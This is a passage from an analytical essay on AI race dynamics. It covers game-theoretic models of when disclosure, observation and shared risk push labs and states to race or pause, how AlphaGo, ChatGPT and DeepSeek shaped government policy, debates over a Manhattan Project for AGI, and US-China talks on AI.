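News that a competitor is ahead can make a company speed up or give up. Suppose, for illustration, that winning a market is worth $10 billion and that speeding up costs $1 billion. If a company thinks it is comfortably ahead, speeding up might raise its chance of winning from 85% to 90%. That is worth only $500 million on average, so it keeps to its planned pace. If it then learns that it is three months behind, speeding up might raise its chance from 30% to 50%. That is worth $2 billion, so it speeds up. But if it learns that it is five years behind, speeding up might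 only raise its chance from 1% to 2%, which is worth $100 million and doesn't justify the cost. A lead is therefore most likely to make a rival speed up when the rival can still close it.

A leader might therefore announce its progress to scare competitors off. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists this among several reasons for a company to reveal a success, along with showing its commitment to the race and stopping others from patenting the idea. But rivals may learn something useful from the announcement. Ding cites a 2026 study in which Shao, Wu and Zhang examined milestones that show both that a project is feasible and that the leader has pulled further ahead. They found that firms disclose such milestones when the discouraging effect is stronger.

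Rivals in AI are probably hard to discourage. According to *The Great AI Game*, a report from the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, open-source models have consistently closed the gap to the frontier within months. A company that expects to catch up that quickly has little reason to abandon the race.

A rival may have a reason to wait, however. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models firms deciding when to release an AI product. Some hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. If being first brings a large advantage, firms instead release too early, and this is more likely when their technologies are similar.

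### When more information makes a race safer

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extended Armstrong and colleagues' model by adding luck. Two states race to build a dangerous technology, and each still gives up some speed if it takes precautions. But the state with the higher score no longer wins for certain. If its lead is the difference between the two scores, then

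chance that the leader wins = 1 / (1 + 2.718^(−m × lead))

The number m is the race's *decisiveness*, or how reliably a small lead turns into victory. With a lead of 0.1, the leader wins about 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the case in which m is infinite.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety increases a state's chance of winning more. If luck mostly determines the winner, a state gains little by being careless.

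Decisiveness also affects whether it helps for states to know each other's capabilities. If two states discover they are far apart, both can be careful, because the leader's position is fairly secure and the other state has little hope of overtaking it, but states that discover they are close will cut safety sharply. In a simulation with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that knowing both capabilities was safer than knowing only one's own when decisiveness (m) was below about 6, and more dangerous when it was higher. States that knew neither capability were always at least as safe as states that knew only their own.

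They illustrate the effects of information with four cases from history.

| What each state knew | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own capability | Low risk: South Africa's secret nuclear weapons programme | High risk: the race for long-range missiles |
| Both capabilities | High risk: the space race | Low risk: most states without nuclear weapons, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty |

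The United States underestimated the Soviet satellite programme and was in no hurry with its own until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. President Eisenhower then made the delayed American project a priority again, and the United States launched a satellite within four months.

Soviet leaders also boasted about their missiles. Nikita Khrushchev said that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", apparently hoping that the United States would back down. The Soviet Union offered no proof, but the US Air Force had already concluded privately that the United States was far behind. The United States responded by building missiles as fast as it could. In 1961, it found out that the Soviet Union had only four missiles, while it had 40 itself. It went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965.

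Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it. The missile race was also partly a contest to build more of the same weapon, whereas the model is about being first with a new one. Still, the missile race is a useful warning to any company that hopes to discourage competitors by exaggerating its lead.

A demonstration can also make a race seem more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb would work and of how long it would take to build, and the United States increased its spending enormously. It went ahead with the first test in 1945 even though some physicists still worried that it would ignite the atmosphere, which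 calculations had shown to be improbable.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when the new technology is an improved version of an existing one. Frontier language models largely fit that description because they improve predictably with scale. Several companies also have frontier models with similar capabilities. If Emery-Xu and colleagues' model applies to these companies, they are in the situation where publishing capabilities does the most harm. Their beliefs also matter, because a company may cut corners if excited news coverage has convinced it that progress is certain, even if it isn't.

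In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions matter as well, the race became more dangerous, because each state benefited less from its own caution. That version is closer to AI, where companies that are slightly behind also train and test powerful models.

### Seeing a rival stop

A company might also want to know whether its rivals are holding back. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

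*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies how observation affects this problem. In its model, two firms advance their technology until each decides to stop for good. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits rises as the leading firm's technology advances. Beyond a certain point, each firm would rather stop, but only if the other stops too.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past that point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too. If the rival takes a long time to find out, the firm that stopped loses ground in the meantime. It can then be rational for both firms to race forever, in which case disaster is certain.

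Faster observation does not always help, though. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that are unsure whether their rival is rational or would keep racing whatever happened. If the firms have very little trust that their rival is rational, both always race to disaster. If trust is high, two rational firms will almost certainly stop. In between, they may either stop at once or race forever. Here, speeding up observation can at first rule out stopping at once, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops. Once observation is fast enough, stopping at once becomes possible again.

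Companies that want to slow down therefore need to be able to check on each other. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, draws the same lesson from these results in *Import AI 468* (2026), which he sums up as "trust, but verify". Public demonstrations don't help much with this, because a company that has stopped developing new models looks the same from outside as one that is developing them in secret.

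Fudenberg and Koh's other model, in which firms can slow down and speed up again, shows how much secrecy could matter. Suppose the two firms have agreed to advance only as fast as safety research, which is half their full speed. If one breaks the agreement and the other takes six months to notice, the first gains a lead equal to three months of work at full speed. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms keep to the slower pace only if each would notice a breach soon enough. Outside evaluators who work within a company and report on its unreleased models, as the non-profit METR could do, would help rivals notice sooner.

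If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead by going faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models laboratories that compete for commercial leadership while sharing the risk of catastrophe. In the model, three racing laboratories pass through the dangerous period of rapid progress in 18 months. A common rule on how much they put into research would stretch this to 69 months, and immediate publication by all three would slow them to the same pace. But no laboratory would want to publish alone, since it would give away its lead and get nothing in return.

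In most of these models, companies can't choose how much their rivals see. According to Ding, this is also true of *The Simple Game Theory of AI Race* (2026) by Biais, Landier and Vives, which Ding groups with other studies of how incomplete observation affects risk-taking and restraint. Ding's own model instead lets a laboratory decide whether to reveal information.

### Warnings that hint at progress

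A laboratory that discovers a dangerous capability in its model can warn the people who need to defend against it. But dangerous capabilities are more common in advanced models, so the warning is also a hint that the laboratory has made progress. Ding models how a rival that sees the warning decides whether to speed up its own research. Confirmation of the danger makes speeding up look riskier, but the hint of progress makes catching up look more valuable.

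The outcome depends on these quantities, shown here with example values:

- *q* = 0.6 is the chance that a laboratory with a dangerous finding is advanced, meaning that it has a valuable lead that the rival could still close.
- *u* = 0.5 is the belief at which the rival speeds up. It does so only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the laboratory is advanced.
- *b* is the laboratory's reward for warning, including the value it places on making an accident less likely.
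- *C* = 5 is the top of the range of reporting costs, such as the expense of checking evidence and removing details that attackers could use. Each laboratory's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 5.
- *K_H* = 2 and *K_L* = 1 are the losses that advanced and less advanced laboratories suffer if the rival speeds up, which Ding calls pursuit.

A laboratory warns if the reward is greater than its reporting cost plus its expected loss from pursuit. Suppose the reward is 2. If the rival never responded to warnings, both kinds of laboratory would warn equally often, and 60% of warnings would come from advanced ones. That is above 50%, so the rival would want to speed up. But if it sped up after every warning, an advanced laboratory would lose its whole reward, so it would not warn. Only less advanced laboratories would warn, and the rival would have no reason to speed up.

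The rival therefore speeds up after some warnings but not others. The chance that it does so is b divided by a threshold:

threshold = K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L) / (q − u) = 2 + (0.4 × 0.5 × 1) / 0.1 = 4

A reward of 1 thus gives a 25% chance of pursuit per warning, and a reward of 2 gives 50%. If q were no higher than u, warnings would never cause pursuit.

With a reward of 2, an advanced laboratory expects to lose 1 from pursuit, so it warns only if its reporting cost is below 1, which happens 20% of the time. A less advanced laboratory expects to lose 0.5 and warns 30% of the time. Given a dangerous finding, the chance of a warning from an advanced laboratory is 0.6 × 20%, or 12%, and the chance of one from a less advanced laboratory is 0.4 × 30%, also 12%. Half of all warnings therefore come from advanced laboratories, so a rival that sees a warning assigns a probability of 0.5 to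 the laboratory being advanced.

For a reward of 1, the same calculation gives a 6% chance of a warning from each kind of laboratory, and the rival's belief is again 0.5. But doubling the reward doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each leads to pursuit. After a dangerous finding, the chance of a warning followed by pursuit therefore rises from 3% to 12%. Someone who counted the warnings and checked their accuracy would find twice as many, with the same accuracy, and could easily miss that the race had intensified.

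### When a warning makes an accident more likely

If a laboratory's only reward for a voluntary warning is a lower risk of an accident, its warnings reduce that risk by more than the pursuit they provoke adds to it. The laboratory would suffer from an accident too, so it would stay silent if it expected a warning to make one more likely.

Subsidies can undo this by paying laboratories to give warnings they would otherwise have considered counterproductive. In the same example, suppose defenders who receive a warning cut the chance of an accident by 1 percentage point, and a rival who speeds up adds 2.5 points. Suppose also that the cut is worth 0.4 to the laboratory, so any reward above 0.4 comes from a subsidy. The table shows the results, calculated from Ding's formulas, when a laboratory has a dangerous finding.

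| Reward (subsidy) | Chance of a warning | Chance of pursuit per warning | Change in accident risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (none) | 4.8% | 10% | −0.036 |
| 0.8 (0.4) | 9.6% | 20% | −0.048 |
| 1 (0.6) | 12% | 25% | −0.045 |
| 2 (1.6) | 24% | 50% | +0.060 |

A small subsidy helps here, because laboratories otherwise ignore the harm an accident would do to others and so warn too rarely. But once the chance of pursuit passes 40%, each warning does more harm than good. In the first three rows, another possible outcome is that nobody warns, because every laboratory fears that its rival would take any warning as proof of progress. Ding considers that outcome less stable.

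Publicity or legal protection for companies that report dangers would have the same effect as a cash subsidy. The reassuring result also does not hold if a warning mainly protects the laboratory's own users while the faster race endangers everyone else.

A confidential channel can solve much of the problem. Suppose the laboratory in the last row could instead report to a smaller group of defenders, without the rival finding out. These defenders cut the risk by only half a point, so the reward is 1.8 instead of 2. The chance of pursuit after a public warning then falls from 50% to 10%, because if it were any higher, advanced laboratories would all switch to the confidential channel. Laboratories report 37% of dangerous findings instead of 24%, and accident risk falls by 0.26 points instead of rising.

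All of this assumes that the rival believes the danger is real. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* considers rivals who suspect that a warning exaggerates the risk to slow them down. Even compelling evidence may then fail to produce joint action, and a warning is most credible when its recipients are close to being able to verify it themselves. A rival who believed in the progress but not in the danger would probably speed up even more readily than the one in Ding's model. Sam Altman, for instance, called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos "fear-based marketing".

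There is little evidence yet of how often real warnings prompt rivals to pursue the same capability. A week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI expanded a programme that gives trusted users access to its cybersecurity tools, but the programme had been running since February. Ding cautions that no public record shows whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. Even if it did, OpenAI could have been reacting to the published benchmark scores rather than the warning. The Navier–Stokes case is better evidence that a developer will respond quickly to signs of a rival's progress, but those signs were rumours of a mathematical breakthrough, not a warning about danger.

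## How governments come to see AI as a race, and the calls for a Manhattan Project

Governments see the same demonstrations as companies and can respond on a larger scale. They can fund research without expecting a profit, ban chip exports, or run a project themselves. But it is harder to show that a demonstration changed a government's policy than to show that ChatGPT caused Google's code red, because policies take months to write and governments usually have several motives for them.

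People most often credit AlphaGo, ChatGPT and DeepSeek's R1 with convincing governments that AI is a race. None of these systems could have caused a catastrophe by itself. The main rival explanation is that the United States and China were already competing over technology, and that people who wanted a tougher policy used each system as an example.

### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean Go champion, in March 2016, and more than 280 million people in China reportedly watched. In May 2017 it beat China's Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. Eight weeks later the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for the country to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In his book *AI Superpowers* (2018), Kai-Fu Lee, the investor who later founded 01.AI, called AlphaGo's success China's "Sputnik moment".

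The match against Ke came too late to have prompted the plan, because China's science minister had said in March 2017 that the government was already drafting it. The match against Lee is a more plausible cause. Paul Mozur reported in The New York Times in July 2017 that two professors who had advised the government on AI thought Lee's defeat had deeply affected Chinese politicians. They said this in the month the plan came out, before the Sputnik story became famous.

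Still, the State Council had listed AI among its priorities for the internet economy in July 2015, eight months before AlphaGo beat Lee, so the match probably made an existing policy larger and more urgent. The State Council's goal was to make China's core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) by 2030, not to race for AGI, and it called for laws and ethical norms to accompany that growth.

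### ChatGPT and an existing rivalry

The United States adopted its most aggressive AI policy nearly eight weeks before ChatGPT came out. On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A national commission led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had warned in 2021 that China could overtake the United States in AI.

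ChatGPT led officials who had never thought about AI to consider it. In April 2023 the Politburo, the top leaders of China's Communist Party, called for attention to "general artificial intelligence" and its risks. ChatGPT probably contributed to this. But the Chinese term can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, so the Politburo's statement is weak evidence of a decision to race.

Every government could see ChatGPT, but most did not conclude that they were in a race. EU lawmakers, for instance, added rules for general-purpose models to their AI Act. This suggests that an AI demonstration is more likely to start talk of a race where officials already have a rival in mind, as they did in Washington.

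Companies have encouraged talk of an AI race. *Against racing to AGI* notes that OpenAI has opposed some regulations, such as rules on the use of copyrighted material, by arguing that they would hurt America's chances against China. Rendall and colleagues compare this to past cases in which groups that had privileged information and stood to gain from competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. Because OpenAI would profit from looser copyright rules, officials have good reason to check its claims about China, even though they may be correct.

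### A wake-up call from DeepSeek

On 27 January 2025, the day Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. R1 had his attention, but his policy was already in place. He had revoked President Biden's order on AI safety on 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1, and three days later he signed another order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. His staff must have prepared both actions before R1 became famous. In July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race".

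R1 had clearer effects on smaller decisions. Within weeks, Australia and several American states banned DeepSeek from government devices. In China, Xi Jinping included DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, in a meeting with leading entrepreneurs that February.

R1 also helped make Chinese open-weight models a lasting concern in Congress. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared them to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which small American phone carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to pay billions of dollars to remove it. The committee recommended building an American alternative to the Chinese models. It also found that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, a faster American advance would also give Chinese developers better models to copy.

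As Rendall and colleagues point out, the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips there under certain conditions. A government that believed it was racing to AGI would presumably keep tightening them. The language has been more consistent than the policy. Quaggin (2026), in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*, described a congressional hearing at which both parties supported keeping America's lead.

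### From an essay to Congress

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, the economist Samuel Hammond called in Politico for a Manhattan Project for AI safety. Within 18 months, a government advisory body was using the phrase to describe a project to build AGI before China.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did much to popularise the idea of a Manhattan Project for AI in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He extrapolated from the improvement between GPT-2 and GPT-4 and concluded that AGI was plausible by 2027. He argued that AI would then automate AI research and soon become far more capable than people. He expected the US government to realise this and to bring the leading developers into a national project by 2027 or 2028. His argument started from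 models the public could use, though he was more interested in where the trend led than in what GPT-4 could do.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its annual report on 19 November 2024. The first of its recommendations (32, by SpaceNews's count) was for Congress to fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Under the proposal, the government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Defense Department would give their supplies its highest priority rating.

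The Commission did not define the goal clearly. It described AGI both as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. An AI that matched an ordinary lawyer might meet the first description but would fail the second.

The almost 800-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in connection with this recommendation. It presents no evidence that China was racing to build AGI, although Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The report also refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. This suggests that no AI specialist had checked the text closely, though it doesn't make the recommendation wrong.

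### What the Commission recommended next

A year later, the Commission's public recommendations no longer included the proposal. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) instead proposed a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030, for computers that use quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary computers. The Commission wrote that it "presumes" China is racing to build quantum computers that can break codes, and is probably hiding its most advanced work. The Commission was open about this being an assumption, but an assumption of secrecy is hard to test, because finding no evidence is what one would expect if China were hiding something.

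One of the 2025 recommendations, on competition in advanced technology, is classified, so it could still include the AGI project. The public proposals on AI were more modest. For example, the Commission wanted cloud rental to be the only way for China to get the most powerful chips it is allowed to use, so that American companies could check who was using them and for what.

The Commission made 30 recommendations in 2026. The summary in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) describes independent security checks for Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses, and a rule requiring companies that export advanced AI chips to China to show that the sales would not use up manufacturing capacity America needs. The summary mentions no AGI project. The Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's bid to control the whole "AI stack", from silicon wafers to finished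 models. The Commission's public concern had shifted from who would build AGI first to how much Americans would depend on Chinese technology.

### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025, Trump signed an order that launched the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order required the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform, and to use AI on problems in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and materials. The department had 270 days to show the platform working on at least one problem.

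Despite the comparison, this is a science programme that uses AI, not a crash effort to build AGI. Its grants are also small compared with an AI company's spending. In 2026 the department offered research teams $293 million. At its rate in the third quarter of that year, Anthropic spent that much on computing and infrastructure in under three days.

The original Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of American economic output in its most expensive year. Companies' spending on AI chips and data centres in 2026 was on course to reach about 3%. A state project to build AGI would therefore matter more for its secrecy, legal powers and single chain of command than for its money.

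Officials have kept describing AI as a race. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025 (Gibbons, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026). Rendall and colleagues report that Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In September 2026, an executive order directed federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, this is the administration's name for all AI, and the order left the legal definition unchanged (*What's In A Name?*, November 2026).

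An American official who talks about winning the race for Super Intelligence may therefore mean chatbots or data centres. Foreign governments might not realise this, and could conclude that the United States had started the project Aschenbrenner predicted.

### Would the first country to build AGI dominate?

Advocates of a state project think the first country to build AGI would gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate every other country. Aschenbrenner argued that AI that automates research could compress decades of military progress into a few years. He compared the resulting gap in military technology to the one in the 1991 Gulf War, when a better-equipped American-led coalition quickly defeated Iraq's large army.

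In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first would be enough to dominate rivals. If AI advanced through 30 levels of capability, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29. A large lead may also be hard to keep, because a rival can train its models on the answers of the leader's models, steal those models or sabotage the leader's data centres. And AI cannot win a war without weapons, which take time to manufacture.

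Aschenbrenner answers that once AI improves itself, a lead of months could become a lead of many levels. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make humans more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country would have the advantage.

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, but argue that this is a reason not to race. If China believed that an American project was about to end its independence, it would have a strong motive to attack first. The race would also make loss of control more likely, and victory would give a few people in the winning government enough power to threaten their country's democracy. Racing would therefore be extremely dangerous if AGI were decisive, and would gain a country little otherwise.

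Rendall and colleagues give some reasons to doubt that China would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and because China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, it is hard to imagine either bombing the other's data centres over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself.

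In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Alexandr Wang and Eric Schmidt, who had led the commission that warned about China in 2021, argue that rivals would notice an American Manhattan Project for AI and move to stop it. The three want to use the threat of attack to prevent a race. Under their proposal, "mutual assured AI malfunction", each state would be ready to disable any project that comes close to superintelligence, starting with covert sabotage and cyberattacks and bombing data centres only as a last resort.

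Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this deserves study but could only slow AI down. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers build the same systems without huge data centres, leaving no obvious target. The threats could also escalate into war, especially if developers become so good at cybersecurity that only bombs would work.

### Is China already racing?

An American project would be more urgent if China already had one, but the original Manhattan Project is a warning against assuming that China does. The United States started that project because it feared a German atomic bomb, and continued it after Allied investigators found in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near having one.

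Most experts in this debate think China has a different goal. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI but want to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes China as competing "on a different axis", focusing on putting AI to use. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for the Commission's staff research series, reports that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights. Developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. China would be unlikely to share its best models this way if it expected them to determine which country dominated the world.

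Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, goes further in *The most dangerous fiction* (2026), concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues say that some of these actors probably believe the story, while others may be exaggerating on purpose.

Advocates can reply that a government would hide such a project, and that public plans from 2017 are a poor guide to what Chinese leaders privately want now. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot also say they are working towards AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. But Alibaba has cloud services to sell, so its plans are poor evidence of what the Chinese government intends.

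The evidence on whether there is an AI race may be changing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that there was no race to AGI yet, partly because governments invested little in frontier AI, researchers moved freely between countries, and many frontier models were open-weight. Rendall and colleagues added that neither country had the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. In November 2026, however, a bulletin in the Commission's *All Announcements* reported that China had proposed rules to restrict exports of frontier AI models. China might only want to protect its companies or retaliate for American chip controls, but these critics had said that this kind of measure was missing.

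*Against racing to AGI* uses a game to examine whether a country should race if its rival might. In the version held by advocates of racing, each country gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, even though both countries would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower two of these numbers. They give each country only 1 point if both race, because a race could end in catastrophe. They give a country that races alone 3 points instead of 4, because AGI might not bring domination. With these numbers, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back.

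With these numbers, though, racing is never the worse choice, since a country whose rival races gets 1 point if it races too and 0 if it doesn't. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a rival isn't certain to race and is less likely to if it sees restraint. They add that cooperation has benefits that would make mutual restraint worth more than being the only one to race. They also leave open whether human extinction is so much worse than foreign domination that a country should refuse to race even if its rival does.

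### Would a government project be more secure?

Aschenbrenner argued that American developers guarded their secrets so poorly that they were practically handing AGI to China, and that only a government could protect those secrets from a determined foreign state. His critics largely accept the first claim. A common scale for AI security has five levels, and the top level requires stopping a well-resourced state's highest-priority operations. According to *Against racing to AGI*, people generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3, and no quick fix would get them to level 4 or 5 within a few months.

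This does not mean the government should race. If China can steal a model soon after an American developer trains it, a faster American project mostly speeds up both countries. Better security would have to come first, and the government could require it of private companies without running a project. Government control also does not guarantee secrecy. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb's design, and the Soviets tested a close copy in 1949.

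A state project would also change who makes the decisions. Gibbons thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons is useful where it shows the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might later harm millions of people. Putting AGI under the government would replace the chief executive with a president, but would not by itself require anyone else's consent. Aschenbrenner considered the replacement a clear improvement, because a president at least answers to voters, courts and Congress.

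Gibbons also points to limits of the comparison. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent of releasing a powerful model for the public to use and improve, and the harm from such a model comes later, when people misuse it. She thinks the US government needs more time to deal with these threats, and a crash programme would give it less.

### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner also considered the risk of losing control of AI. He argued that a country with a "healthy lead" could use part of it to work on safety, for example by pausing for a few months to study how well its AI follows instructions. It could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. A country that was only slightly ahead would not have these options.

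This fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a leader takes more precautions when its rival is further behind. But Rendall and colleagues object that several other things would have to go right. China would have to let the United States get that far ahead without attacking, then either accept American rules or lose a confrontation without doing more damage than the United States could bear. The American government would also have to want to use its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, because it has said it intends to pursue "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for whether superintelligent AI would do what people want.

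In practice, a leader would also have to know when to stop, and a government that had spent years telling voters it must win might find it hard to announce a pause when it was close to winning.

### When self-interest favours a pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory to work out when two self-interested states would both choose a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, each state either races or pauses. A state that pauses poses no risk, while one that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a disaster for everyone. They based that figure loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

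A state values a safe victory at 1. If its rival wins safely, it gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when W is 1. A disaster is worth −C to both states. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is never worse than the worst possible defeat, but here C can be as large as a state thinks it should be.

Luck also affects who wins. The leader's chance of winning follows the formula in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, but with decisiveness, m, replaced by uncertainty about the technology, σ, where σ = 1/m. A state that races while its rival pauses gains as much as if its lead had grown by 0.15.

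Suppose two equal states have a W of 1 and a σ of 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe victory, so pausing is worth 0.5 to each. If one races instead, its chance of winning rises to 82%, but only 85% of those victories are safe, so racing is worth about 0.69 − 0.12C. That is less than 0.5 if C is more than about 1.6. A moratorium is then stable, because neither state would gain by leaving it.

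The table shows how large C must be in different situations, calculated from Roussel and colleagues' formulas.

| Situation | A shared pause is stable if C is above | A shared pause is the only stable outcome if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The same, with more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The same as the first row, with a smaller prize (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
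| The same as the first row, but one state leads by 0.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

When C is between the two numbers in a row, both states would rather pause together than race together, but each will race if it expects the other to. Trust and inspections matter in this case. Persuading states that the winner would gain less, or that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, makes a pause easier to sustain, while excited talk about an imminent and decisive victory makes it harder.

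The last row bears on Aschenbrenner's argument because it shows that a large lead can make a shared moratorium harder to reach, even though it makes it easier for the leader to be careful. The leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states choose the same policy, so it can accept a pause. But the state behind has little to lose and could overtake a leader that stops, so it keeps racing unless it thinks a disaster would be at least 3.6 times as bad as victory would be good.

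The result depends on some generous assumptions. In the model, one of the paused states still ends up with superintelligence, and it is perfectly safe, so the pause is not really a ban. A lasting moratorium would leave both states without the benefits of superintelligence, a loss the formulas don't include. The model also allows only two states, treats each as a single decision-maker, and ends when one wins. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it can be safe. Dung is also a co-author, so his papers against racing are not independent support for this one.

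How bad leaders believe a disaster would be matters most. Roussel and colleagues think the belief that it would be severe is growing stronger, citing polls, open letters from researchers and the safety institutes that governments began setting up in 2023. They accept that there still seems to be little room for a moratorium. A poll in which 61% of Americans say AI threatens humanity also doesn't show what a president would risk to stay ahead of China.

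### Washington and Beijing start talking

Talks between the two governments are better evidence of what their leaders believe. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on a limit, that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Three days later the Commission, a different part of the American government, recommended a race by calling for its Manhattan Project.

The talks widened under Trump. Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States had announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents after a summit that month. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*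 (December 2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that month that no written statement from the talks included this.

The talks followed a year in which officials had learned from Anthropic's Mythos how much damage AI could do to computer security, so alarm about AI's abilities probably helped put the subject on the agenda. The leaders would probably have met anyway, since they had trade and Taiwan to discuss. If neither government would pause without trusting the other, an incident channel is a sensible start, because it lets each explain an accident before the other mistakes it for an attack. Neither could use it to find out whether the other was secretly training a more powerful model.

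## How much sooner AI arrives as a result

Extra money, new developers and government support should all make AGI arrive sooner. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in early 2023, Christiano and Habryka tried to estimate how much sooner AGI would arrive because of ChatGPT's release. Christiano estimated one to four weeks, and Habryka estimated eight to sixteen.

### From $10 billion to a few weeks

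Habryka first treated the release as equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, mainly because it had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano thought this was far too high. He expected people's beliefs about language models to catch up with reality soon anyway, so he preferred to ask how much investment the release had brought forward, and by how long.

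Part of the disagreement was over which investment to count. Christiano had been thinking of investment in OpenAI, but Habryka meant the whole industry, and guessed that it would invest $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023. Habryka also guessed that investment varied by about 50% from year to year and that products taking off explained half of that variation. By these guesses, such products explained $50 billion to $125 billion, so ChatGPT would need to account for only 8% to 20% of that to be responsible for $10 billion of investment.

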